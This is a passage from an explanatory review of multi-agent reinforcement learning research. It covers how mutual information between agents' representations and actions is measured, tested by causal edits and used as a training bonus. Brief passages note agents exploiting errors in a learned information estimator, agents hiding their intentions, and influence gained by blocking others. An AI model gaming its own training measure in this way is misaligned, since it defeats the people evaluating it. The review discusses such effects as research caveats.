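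The evidence so far is correlational, like the curves of Jin and colleagues. The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity just before its network computed the action. The chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away. As a control, they removed 25 random dimensions that did not overlap with the shared ones but accounted for a similar amount of variance. This did not significantly reduce social behaviour.

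The result shows that chasing depended on something in the shared dimensions. A statement from UCLA Health, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, goes further, concluding that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". But the activity that the intervention removed from one agent may matter for reasons other than its correlation with the partner's activity. The two agents are usually close together during a chase, so activity that represents each agent's own position will also be correlated. Removing it could make a chaser worse at moving anywhere. Zhang and colleagues did find that the partner's behaviour explained part of the strongest shared dimension after they had accounted for the agent's own behaviour, so that dimension did not represent only the chaser itself. A stricter control would remove dimensions that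 matter just as much for movement but are unrelated to the partner.

### Correlated activity and information about actions

Shared dimensions compare activity in two networks, while I(Z_i; A_j) compares activity in one network with another agent's behaviour. Either can be high without the other. If two agents' networks both count the steps of an episode, their activity is strongly correlated, but the count may provide no information about what either agent will do. Conversely, if a blind teammate's network always gives left and right equal probability, its activity is constant and cannot correlate with anything, but an observer that recognises the teammate's moves still has 1 bit of information about each move.

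In the mice, too, recorded behaviour explained only a minority of the shared activity. Information about behaviour was concentrated in the shared dimensions of GABAergic neurons, where the behaviour of both animals together explained about twice as much of the variance as it did in those neurons' activity as a whole, but this was still only about 28%. Removing shared dimensions is therefore a different test from removing information about a teammate's action, although the same kind of edit can do both.

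### A protocol for Z

The following procedure would test whether an agent trained with IBORM uses what z contains about a teammate's choice of target:

1. Freeze all the networks and record z, the teammate's choice and the agent's own choice over many episodes.
2. On some of these episodes, find the directions in z that distinguish the teammate's choices.
3. On other episodes, remove these directions from z, or replace their values with values from an episode in which the teammate made a different choice.
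4. Give the edited z to the decision network, keep its other inputs the same and compare the agent's choices before and after.
5. Repeat with random edits of the same size.
6. Let the edited agents play whole episodes and compare conflicts and reward.

A direction is a list of weights v, here with length 1, and v · z is the weighted sum it gives for z. The two kinds of edit in step 3 are

removal: z′ = z − (v · z) v

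swap: z′ = z + (v · z_source − v · z) v

For example, let z be (3, 1) and v be (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum v · z is then 2.6, and removal changes z to (1.44, −1.08), which makes the sum 0. If the sum in the source episode is −1, the swap changes z to (0.84, −1.88). Neither edit changes the component of z perpendicular to v.

Swaps allow a more specific prediction than removal. Suppose an agent is about to choose target 4 while its teammate heads for target 2. If a swap makes z indicate that the teammate is heading for target 4, an agent that uses this information should become less likely to choose target 4. If the swap makes z indicate target 5, the agent should avoid target 5. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The source episodes need similar layouts, because target 4 is in a different place in each episode.

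The CIC formula can summarise the results. For each choice k the teammate could make, the experimenter edits z to indicate k and records the agent's action probabilities. The experimenter then follows steps 4 to 6 of the CIC calculation, with k in place of the message and p(k) as the probability that the teammate chooses k. An agent that always heads for the leftmost target would score zero, however high its I(Z; A).

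#### Finding the right directions

Editing a model along the direction found by an accurate probe may not change the model's output as intended. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for the direction that represents a person's birth year in the language model Llama-2-7B. They swapped the value along that direction between people and checked whether the model's prediction moved to the other person's decade. The direction from an ordinary linear regression fitted the birth years best, but swapping values along it worked no better than making no edit, with a mean squared error in the predicted decade of 13.7 in both cases.

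The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activity, the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ / n)

where n is the number of samples and λ is zero for ordinary regression. If one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, its weight is 0.5. A direction that barely varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, gets a weight of 10 and dominates the probe, even if the network never uses it. Setting λ / n to 0.01 reduces the second weight to 0.1 and leaves the first almost unchanged.

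With a suitable λ, the error after a swap fell to 7.1. A method that searched directly for the direction with the most accurate swaps reached 6.4. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the intervention's effect rather than by the probe's accuracy. In the protocol for z, researchers should choose λ on the episodes from step 2, so that the final test uses fresh episodes.

#### A fair random edit

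Because z has only 16 dimensions, fully random edits in step 5 would also remove much of the information about the teammate's choice. A linear classifier for seven targets uses up to six directions, and six random directions would on average include 6/16, or 37.5%, of any given direction. Researchers can avoid this overlap by choosing random directions at right angles to the ones under test, as Zhang and colleagues did. The random edits should also change z by the same distance on average as the edits under test.

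*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) proposes further comparisons for networks with memory, including an edit that changes nothing and one that points to the wrong target. It also requires an edit to produce the intended course of events over later steps, because an immediate change may fade or have unintended consequences.

#### When an edit has no effect

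If removal changes nothing, the agent may still be using the information. Linear removal can leave nonlinearly encoded information behind, so researchers should train a new, more flexible probe on the edited z. If that probe can still identify the teammate's choice, the removal was incomplete. The decision network may also be able to infer the choice from the teammate's position, as the agents in the matrix games could infer their opponent's action from the reward tables.

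A lack of effect on reward is even weaker evidence that the agent does not use z. The agent might switch to another free target that is just as good, so its behaviour would depend on z even though its reward stayed the same.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that interventions of this kind worked on an agent that had learned to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes could read from the agent's memory the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. By changing these representations, the experimenters could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan. This shows that such a network can use a representation of its own future actions. The agent acted alone, but the same approach could test whether an agent uses its representation of a teammate's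 future actions.

### Edits that create unfamiliar states

Editing a representation may create one that the network never produces by itself. The agent's response could then show how the network handles strange input rather than how it normally makes decisions. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods, including swaps, created representations unlike those the network normally produces.

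Swaps can produce states outside a network's normal range. Suppose all of its normal states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Similarly, a swap in z could combine a teammate's position with a move the teammate could not have made from there.

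An edit can produce the predicted behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to examples of B. The network then classified them all as A, as expected, but in one of the two cases it did so only through a unit that is inactive for every normal input. An experimenter who looked only at the output would have wrongly concluded that the edit had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

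A departure from normal states does not matter if later layers do not use the unusual part of the state, because that part then cannot affect the agent's choice. Some changes have no effect in one situation but alter behaviour in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in many contexts and reporting how far the edited states depart from normal ones. They also trained the search for directions to keep edited states close to averages of natural states with the same contents. In an artificial task, this reduced their measure of distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the edits remained more than 99% accurate. They caution that smaller departures reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

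The random edits in the protocol partly address the objection. If unfamiliarity alone disrupted the agent, random edits that moved z equally far from its normal states should disrupt it about as much. But they would not rule out a hidden unit that responds only to one particular edit.

Another option is to train one team from scratch with the information and another without it, as Lowe and colleagues recommend for comparing rewards. Neither team then meets unfamiliar input. But this shows whether the information is useful for learning the task. It doesn't show whether the original agents used it, because the team trained without it may have found another solution.

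With IBORM, an experimenter can almost entirely avoid artificial states. Its encoder receives a teammate's previous and current positions, so the experimenter can change the previous position and let the encoder compute a new z. Suppose the teammate is now at (0, 0), with one target at (3, 4) and another at (4, −3). If its previous position was (−0.6, −0.8), it was moving towards the first target. Changing that position to (−0.8, 0.6) keeps the step one metre long but points it towards the second target. The teammate's current position, the targets and the agent's own observation stay the same, and the new z could occur in normal play.

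If the agent's choice changes, the agent must be responding to the teammate's last move. This edit can't show which directions in z are responsible, because the encoder may change all 16 numbers in z. Replacing only the values along the directions that distinguish the teammate's choices with those from the new z would show how much of the response depends on these directions.

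## Training agents to increase mutual information

If agents cooperate better because they have information about one another, training them to have more of it should raise their reward. IBORM's loss already includes a small bonus for such information, and too large a bonus lowered the reward. Other researchers have made information between agents a larger part of the training goal, in several forms, and some have penalised it instead.

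### Which information

The quantities used have similar formulas but reward different things. For two agents with actions A_1 and A_2 in state S:

| Quantity | High when |
|---|---|
| I(A_1; A_2) | the two actions vary together |
| I(A_1; A_2 \| S) | the actions depend on each other even for someone who knows the state |
| I(S; A_1, A_2) | the team does many different things, and the state determines which |
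| I(Z_1; A_2) | agent 1's representation reveals agent 2's action |
| I(Z_1; Z_2) | agent 1's representation reveals the hidden state of agent 2's network |

The first three involve only behaviour and the state, so results about them do not automatically apply to representations. There is a connection in one direction, however. If agent 1 computes its action from Z_1 alone, and nothing else links the two actions, the data processing inequality gives

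I(A_1; A_2) ≤ I(Z_1; A_2)

Training that makes the agents' actions share more information therefore also raises the minimum information that Z_1 must contain about the teammate's action. But increasing the information in Z_1 does not necessarily make the actions share more, because an agent can represent its teammate's action without using it to choose its own.

### A game in which information and reward come apart

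Suppose two agents each go left or right, in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, the team earns 10 points if both go left and 4 if both go right. In the second, these payments are reversed. The team earns nothing if the agents go different ways. Here are four possible teams:

| Team | I(A_1; A_2) | I(A_1; A_2 \| S) | I(S; A_1, A_2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the higher-paying option | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 10 |
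| Both take the lower-paying option | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 4 |
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Agent 1 tosses a coin, agent 2 copies it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 7 |

The agents in the second team respond perfectly to the situation and always match each other, but on the wrong option. Their mutual information is as high as the best team's on all three measures, yet they earn less than the team that ignores the situation and has no mutual information. This is because the reward here depends only on which action goes with which situation, and mutual information does not measure that. A bonus for mutual information can push agents to coordinate, but they can learn what to coordinate on only from the task reward.

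### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what other agents do. In the basic version, agent k acts first and agent j sees k's action before choosing its own. The calculation resembles the causal influence of communication, with an action in place of a message. It compares j's action probabilities given k's actual action with their average over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by k's probability of taking each, while everything else j sees and remembers stays fixed. The bonus for k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and k's total reward is a weighted sum of this bonus and the environment reward.

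Suppose j goes left with probability 0.8 after one of k's actions and 0.2 after the other, and k takes the first action 90% of the time. The average probability of left is then 0.74. The common action gives k a bonus of only 0.010 nats, because j behaves almost as it would on average, while the rare action gives 0.637 nats. Weighted by how often k takes each action, the bonus averages 0.073 nats, which equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected bonus is I(A_k; A_j | z), where z is everything else that j's choice depends on. They reward each action separately because this shows the agent which of its actions had an effect.

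Whether such a bonus helps depends on what the other agent can see. In the two-action game, both agents see the situation, so the best team has no influence to reward. To earn the bonus, agent 1 has to be unpredictable. If it takes the higher-paying option with probability p and agent 2 copies it, the team's task reward is 4 + 6p and the influence is h(p), the entropy of a choice with probability p. With a bonus of β points per bit, the total is highest at

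p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−6/β))

For β = 2, p is 8/9, and the average task reward falls from 10 to 9.33. But if agent 2 cannot see the situation, it has to rely on agent 1's action. Agent 1 then gets the full bit of influence by always taking the better-rewarded option, so the bonus does not reduce the task reward.

The games that Jaques and colleagues used were of the second kind, because each agent saw only part of the field. Five agents collected apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. The total rewards at the end of training were:

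| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three forms of influence did better than standard training in both games, though none beat the earlier method in both. In one Cleanup team, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

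The last row of the table is the most relevant to representations. Each of these agents had an extra network that learned to predict the other agents' next actions, and the agent used those predictions to estimate its own influence. In a control, agents trained the same network but received no bonus for influence. Learning to predict the others helped somewhat by itself, but adding the bonus consistently helped further.

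These figures come from the best settings for each method, with five seeds each. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester makes the total misleadingly high. They warn that influence need not be cooperative, because an agent can also change another's behaviour by blocking its path. They argue that influence through messages is safer, because the listener learns only from its own reward and can ignore useless messages. Agents that were more influenced by messages earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. Some of this correlation may reflect settings that made every part of training work better.

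### The commons game

Cuervo and Alzate tested an information bonus in a game much like Harvest, with ten agents that could also shoot one another out of play for 25 steps. Each agent's loss fell as mutual information increased between its own action probabilities and an encoding of the agents around it one step later. The encoding stood in for those agents' actions. They ran the game 30 times with the bonus and 30 times without it.

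With the bonus, each agent eventually collected an average of 293 apples per 1,000 steps, compared with 212 without it. The apples were also shared more equally, with an equity score of 0.95 instead of 0.75, and agents spent less time out of play. The two groups differed only in the bonus and there were many runs, so the bonus very probably caused the improvement.

It is less clear that the improvement came from information about other agents. Maximising mutual information also rewards an agent for varying its actions, which Cuervo and Alzate note encourages exploration. A comparison group with an equally strong bonus for variety alone would have separated the two effects. The estimate is also hard to interpret because it uses a network's average prediction of the neighbours' actions instead of shuffled pairs. A scoring network might distinguish such averages from real data even if agents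 did not affect one another.

The estimated mutual information peaked at 0.10 after about three million steps, compared with 0.01 without the bonus, and then fell even as the agents collected more apples. Cuervo and Alzate attribute the fall to the policies becoming less varied, which lowered the maximum possible mutual information.

### When poor coordination is also strongly correlated

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, showed that rewarding information can hold a team back. In their example, two agents choose which of three animals to rescue, and the team's reward depends on both choices:

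| | Partner rescues A | Partner rescues B | Partner rescues C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rescues A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent rescues B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent rescues C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to rescue A, but it is hard to find. With a partner that picks an animal at random, going for A earns −6.3 on average, B earns −5.7 and C earns 3.7, so untrained agents soon learn to prefer C. From there they can improve to B, but getting from B to A is much harder because the first agent to try it loses the team 30 points. Even with a partner that rescues only A or B, going for A is the best choice only if the partner goes for A more than about 77% of the time. If the partner is equally likely to choose either, going for A earns −9.5 on average and going for C earns 3.

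A bonus for correlated behaviour makes this trap harder to escape, since two agents that reliably rescue B together are already highly correlated. Li and colleagues compared their method with two that reward mutual information indiscriminately. One was Kim and colleagues' algorithm, which rewards mutual information between agents' actions, and the other rewards it between each agent's behaviour and a signal that all agents share. Agents trained with either of these settled on B or C more often than agents trained with the new method. Under the correlation measures that the two older methods use, rescuing B or C could score even higher than rescuing A.

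PMIC uses the information between the state and the joint action, which splits into three parts:

I(S; A_1, A_2) = H(A_1, A_2) − H(A_1 | S) − H(A_2 | A_1, S)

This quantity is high when the team's actions vary overall, each agent's action is predictable from the state, and its partner's action is predictable from the state and the agent's own action. Maximizing it is not enough to avoid the trap, as the two-action game shows. The remedy is to increase it for good episodes and decrease it for bad ones.

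The method keeps two stores of past episodes. An episode goes into the good store if its return exceeds both the average return of recent episodes and the lowest return in that store. Otherwise it goes into the bad store. When the good store is full, each episode added to it replaces the worst one there. Suppose the recent average is 5 and the worst episode in the good store earned 6. An episode in which both agents rescue B earns 7 and counts as good, while one in which both rescue C earns 5 and counts as bad. Once the team has improved enough that the good store contains nothing below 7, another episode that earns 7 counts as bad, and only a better one, such as one that earns the 11 points for A, can enter.

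MINE estimates the information in the good store, and another network, CLUB, estimates it in the bad store. MINE's formula is based on a lower bound, which suits a quantity to be raised, and CLUB's is based on an upper bound, which suits one to be lowered. At each step, the agents receive

task reward + α · (MINE's score) − β · (CLUB's score)

where α and β are weights. If both weights are 0.1 and a joint action scores 2.0 on the first network and 0.5 on the second, the bonus is 0.15 points. If the scores are the other way round, the agents lose 0.15 points.

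Li and colleagues also tested the two halves of the method separately. In the first experiment, new agents quickly learned to rescue A when MINE was trained only on episodes in which both agents rescued A, and settled on C when it was trained only on episodes with C. In the second, they began penalising mutual information after two million steps in a policy that was stuck on a less valuable animal, and its reward gradually rose above that of a policy without the penalty.

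Adding PMIC to existing algorithms improved their results across six tasks with simulated particles, two with simulated robots and six StarCraft maps. Rewarding mutual information indiscriminately, as Kim and colleagues' algorithm does, also had some benefit. In a predator-prey task with 24 predators, only agents trained with PMIC or Kim and colleagues' algorithm learned to work together, though the latter took three times as long. A related algorithm that rewards only varied behaviour failed, which suggests that the information bonus did more than encourage exploration.

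It is unclear what the bonus in PMIC measures. MINE learns from good episodes and then scores the agents' current actions. Li and colleagues explain that only behaviour resembling the good episodes gets a high score, which is close to imitating past successes and avoiding past failures. Replacing the two stores with one ordinary store made the method worse, so much of its benefit comes from sorting episodes by return, which uses the reward. The method also did worse with other forms of mutual information. Its weights need tuning for each task, and there is no proof that it finds the best behaviour.

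### Limiting information to cope with faulty teammates

An agent that relies heavily on its teammates is vulnerable when one of them breaks down. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) therefore subtracts information from the reward:

r − λ I(H; A)

Here H is the agents' histories of observations and actions (not entropy), A is their joint action and λ is a weight. A faulty teammate affects the others through what they observe, so agents whose actions depend less on their histories are harder to disrupt. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this objective is a lower bound on a combination of normal performance and performance against the worst possible behaviour by some of the agents, so the team can train without faulty or hostile teammates.

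In six StarCraft tasks and one robot swarm task, teams trained with the penalty were more robust than teams trained against simulated attackers, and their training took less time. On real robots, the method did 14.29% better than the best alternative. With a suitable weight, the penalty also slightly improved normal cooperation.

However, the penalty applies to all information in the history, including information the task requires. In the two-action game, always going left scores 7 and following the situation scores 10 − λ, so a penalty of more than 3 points per bit would make always going left the better choice. Still, the experiments show that a team can cooperate just as well, and more reliably, when its actions contain less information about what its members have observed. Low mutual information can therefore indicate either a robust team or a poorly coordinated one.

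### Influencing and being influenced

Jaques and colleagues' bonus rewards an agent for affecting others but not for responding to them. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) rewarded both in *Wanting to be Understood*. In their experiment, two simulated agents move around a circle, and each senses only whether it is crossing something, which could be the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a distance. The signal is the same in all three cases, so an agent can recognise its partner only by how the partner reacts.

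The *influence* reward is based on the mutual information between crossings an agent causes by moving and those it then senses while still. The *impressionability* reward is based on the mutual information between crossings the agent senses while still and those it then causes by moving. Each reward is the information in the last 20 short stretches of interaction minus that in the first 15 of those 20, so an agent earns it when the information has recently increased. When agents had both rewards and no task, most of their crossings were with each other. Agents with only a curiosity reward showed no such preference.

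Removing the impressionability reward made no difference in the first experiment, because the agents took turns influencing each other. It did matter in a second experiment, where one agent knew which half of the circle its partner should be in and earned a point for every step the partner spent there, while the partner earned nothing. With both information rewards, the first agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half. Without them, the partner did not cooperate, and with the influence reward alone, the first agent did worse. Fernando and colleagues conclude that being open to influence is useful for teaching and learning. In this task, though, only the influencing agent earned points, and it had learned to reward its partner with interaction itself.

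An agent can also seek control over its own future instead of over other agents. *Empowerment* is the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and its own later state. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended it to several agents by treating each agent's actions as noise for the others. When the future state is a single number, their formula reduces to

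E = ½ ln(1 + own effect / (sensor noise + effect of the others))

where each effect is a variance. If an agent's own effect is 9 and the sensor noise is 1, its empowerment is 1.15 nats when it is alone. If another agent adds an effect of 8, it falls to 0.35 nats.

They tested this on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent turned one pendulum and tried to maximise its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and held it there, and the tendon kept the weaker agent from doing the same. When their strengths were similar, they could cooperate so that both pendulums ended up upright, although each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. When one agent helped the other by maximising the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could get its pendulum upright with much less strength.

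### Predicting a partner's hidden states

*ToM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to anticipate its partner's reasoning. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. As the partner writes out its reasoning, the method records ten of its hidden states. The other copy sees only its own side of the game and learns to produce ten vectors that point in the same directions as those hidden states. The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors and the hidden states, so it is 0 when every pair points the same way. In play, the agent first produces its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

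This should usually increase the information an agent has about its partner's hidden states, but high cosine similarity does not guarantee high mutual information. If all the partner's hidden states pointed in roughly the same direction, an agent could score well by always predicting that direction, even if it had no information about the partner's state at the time.

The training includes no task reward, so the results in play are a fair test of whether the predictions help. For comparison, another version learned to write a summary of the partner's reasoning in words:

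| Test | Untrained | Summary in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, a cooking game (average score) | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Decrypto, decoding a teammate's clues | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, intercepting opponents' clues | 87.4% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

In Overcooked, an agent that was told its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the training achieved about half of the possible gain. It also helped with unfamiliar partners, raising the score by an average of 17.3 points with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked agents multiple-choice questions with six options. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.0% on the partner's next action, and from 41.7% to 52.3% on what the partner believed the agent was trying to do. The second question is a rare test of whether an agent can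 work out how its partner sees it. However, the correct answers came from prompting the partner, whose stated beliefs may not be the ones it acts on.

### The same information can help or harm the other agent

In Decrypto, a team exchanges clues to a secret code while an interceptor tries to crack it. The training made the model better as a teammate and as an interceptor, and both roles benefit from reading someone's intentions from their clues.

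The two-target example from the start shows why mutual information cannot distinguish the two uses. Agent 1's representation predicts agent 2's choice with 80% accuracy and has 0.278 bits of information about it. Suppose agent 1 picks whatever it predicts agent 2 will pick. If both agents gain a point when their choices match and lose one when they differ, each earns 0.6 points per round on average. If only agent 2's scoring is reversed, the mutual information is still 0.278 bits and agent 1 still earns 0.6 points per round, but agent 2 loses 0.6.

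In the second game, agent 2 would do better to become unpredictable, so information that is high early in training may fall as agent 2 learns. Jaques and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents learned to signal or hide their intentions by raising or lowering the information their actions give about their goals.

### When the measure is also the goal

Training agents to increase mutual information makes a high value weaker evidence that they use information about one another. Suppose that, without a bonus for mutual information, 80% of teams whose members use such information have high mutual information, compared with 20% of other teams. A high value then makes the odds that a team's members use the information four times as high. If a bonus raises both figures to 95%, a high value leaves the odds unchanged, because teams are equally likely to have one whether or not their members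 use the information.

Cuervo and Alzate, for example, use a cooperation index that multiplies the apples collected by the normalised information estimate, which the bonus also rewards. The bonus raised the index almost fivefold, from 3.0 to 14.5, but the harvest by only 39%. Most of the difference in the index therefore comes from the information estimate, which the agents were trained to increase.

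Agents can also learn to exploit errors in MINE's scoring network, because training them to increase its estimate can favour behaviour for which the estimate is too high. Measuring with a new estimator, trained after the agents' networks are frozen, would reveal some of these errors. Testing whether the agents use the information would still require an intervention or an outcome that they did not train on.

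### Coordination about the goal in groups of language models

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how agents coordinate without training them on the measure. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with groups of ten language-model agents, mainly GPT-4.1. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't communicate or know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

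Agents that all react in the same way can easily fail. If the target is 250 and all ten agents say 20, the total of 200 is too low. If all of them then add 10, the total of 300 is too high, and the group can alternate between these totals indefinitely. If only five of them add 10, the group succeeds. The agents therefore need to pursue the same goal but respond differently.

Riedl measured information about the group's next error, meaning how far the total will be from the target. For three agents with current guesses X_1, X_2 and X_3 and a next error V, the measures are

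I_3 = I(X_1, X_2, X_3; V)

G_3 = I_3 − the highest value for any two of the three agents

I_3 measures how closely the agents' behaviour is tied to the group's result, and G_3 measures whether the third agent adds anything to the best pair. Riedl also used partial information decomposition to look for information that two agents provide only together. To rule out chance, Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One broke the link between guesses and particular agents, and the other shifted agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others.

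The groups differed only in their instructions. With the rules alone, the agents' behaviour contained joint information about the future but showed little sign that they were complementing one another. Giving each agent a different personality produced stable differences between them. The agents complemented one another in a way that served the goal only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, performance improved only when these agents were both integrated and different from one another.

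Because the agents were not trained to increase these measures, the differences between groups are better evidence than a rise under an information bonus would be. They show that instructions can change how agents coordinate, but not that coordination caused the better performance, since the instructions may also have improved each agent's guesses separately. Short games also make such estimates unreliable, so Riedl reduced the guesses to two levels and corrected for the upward bias of small samples. The main results held with other estimators.
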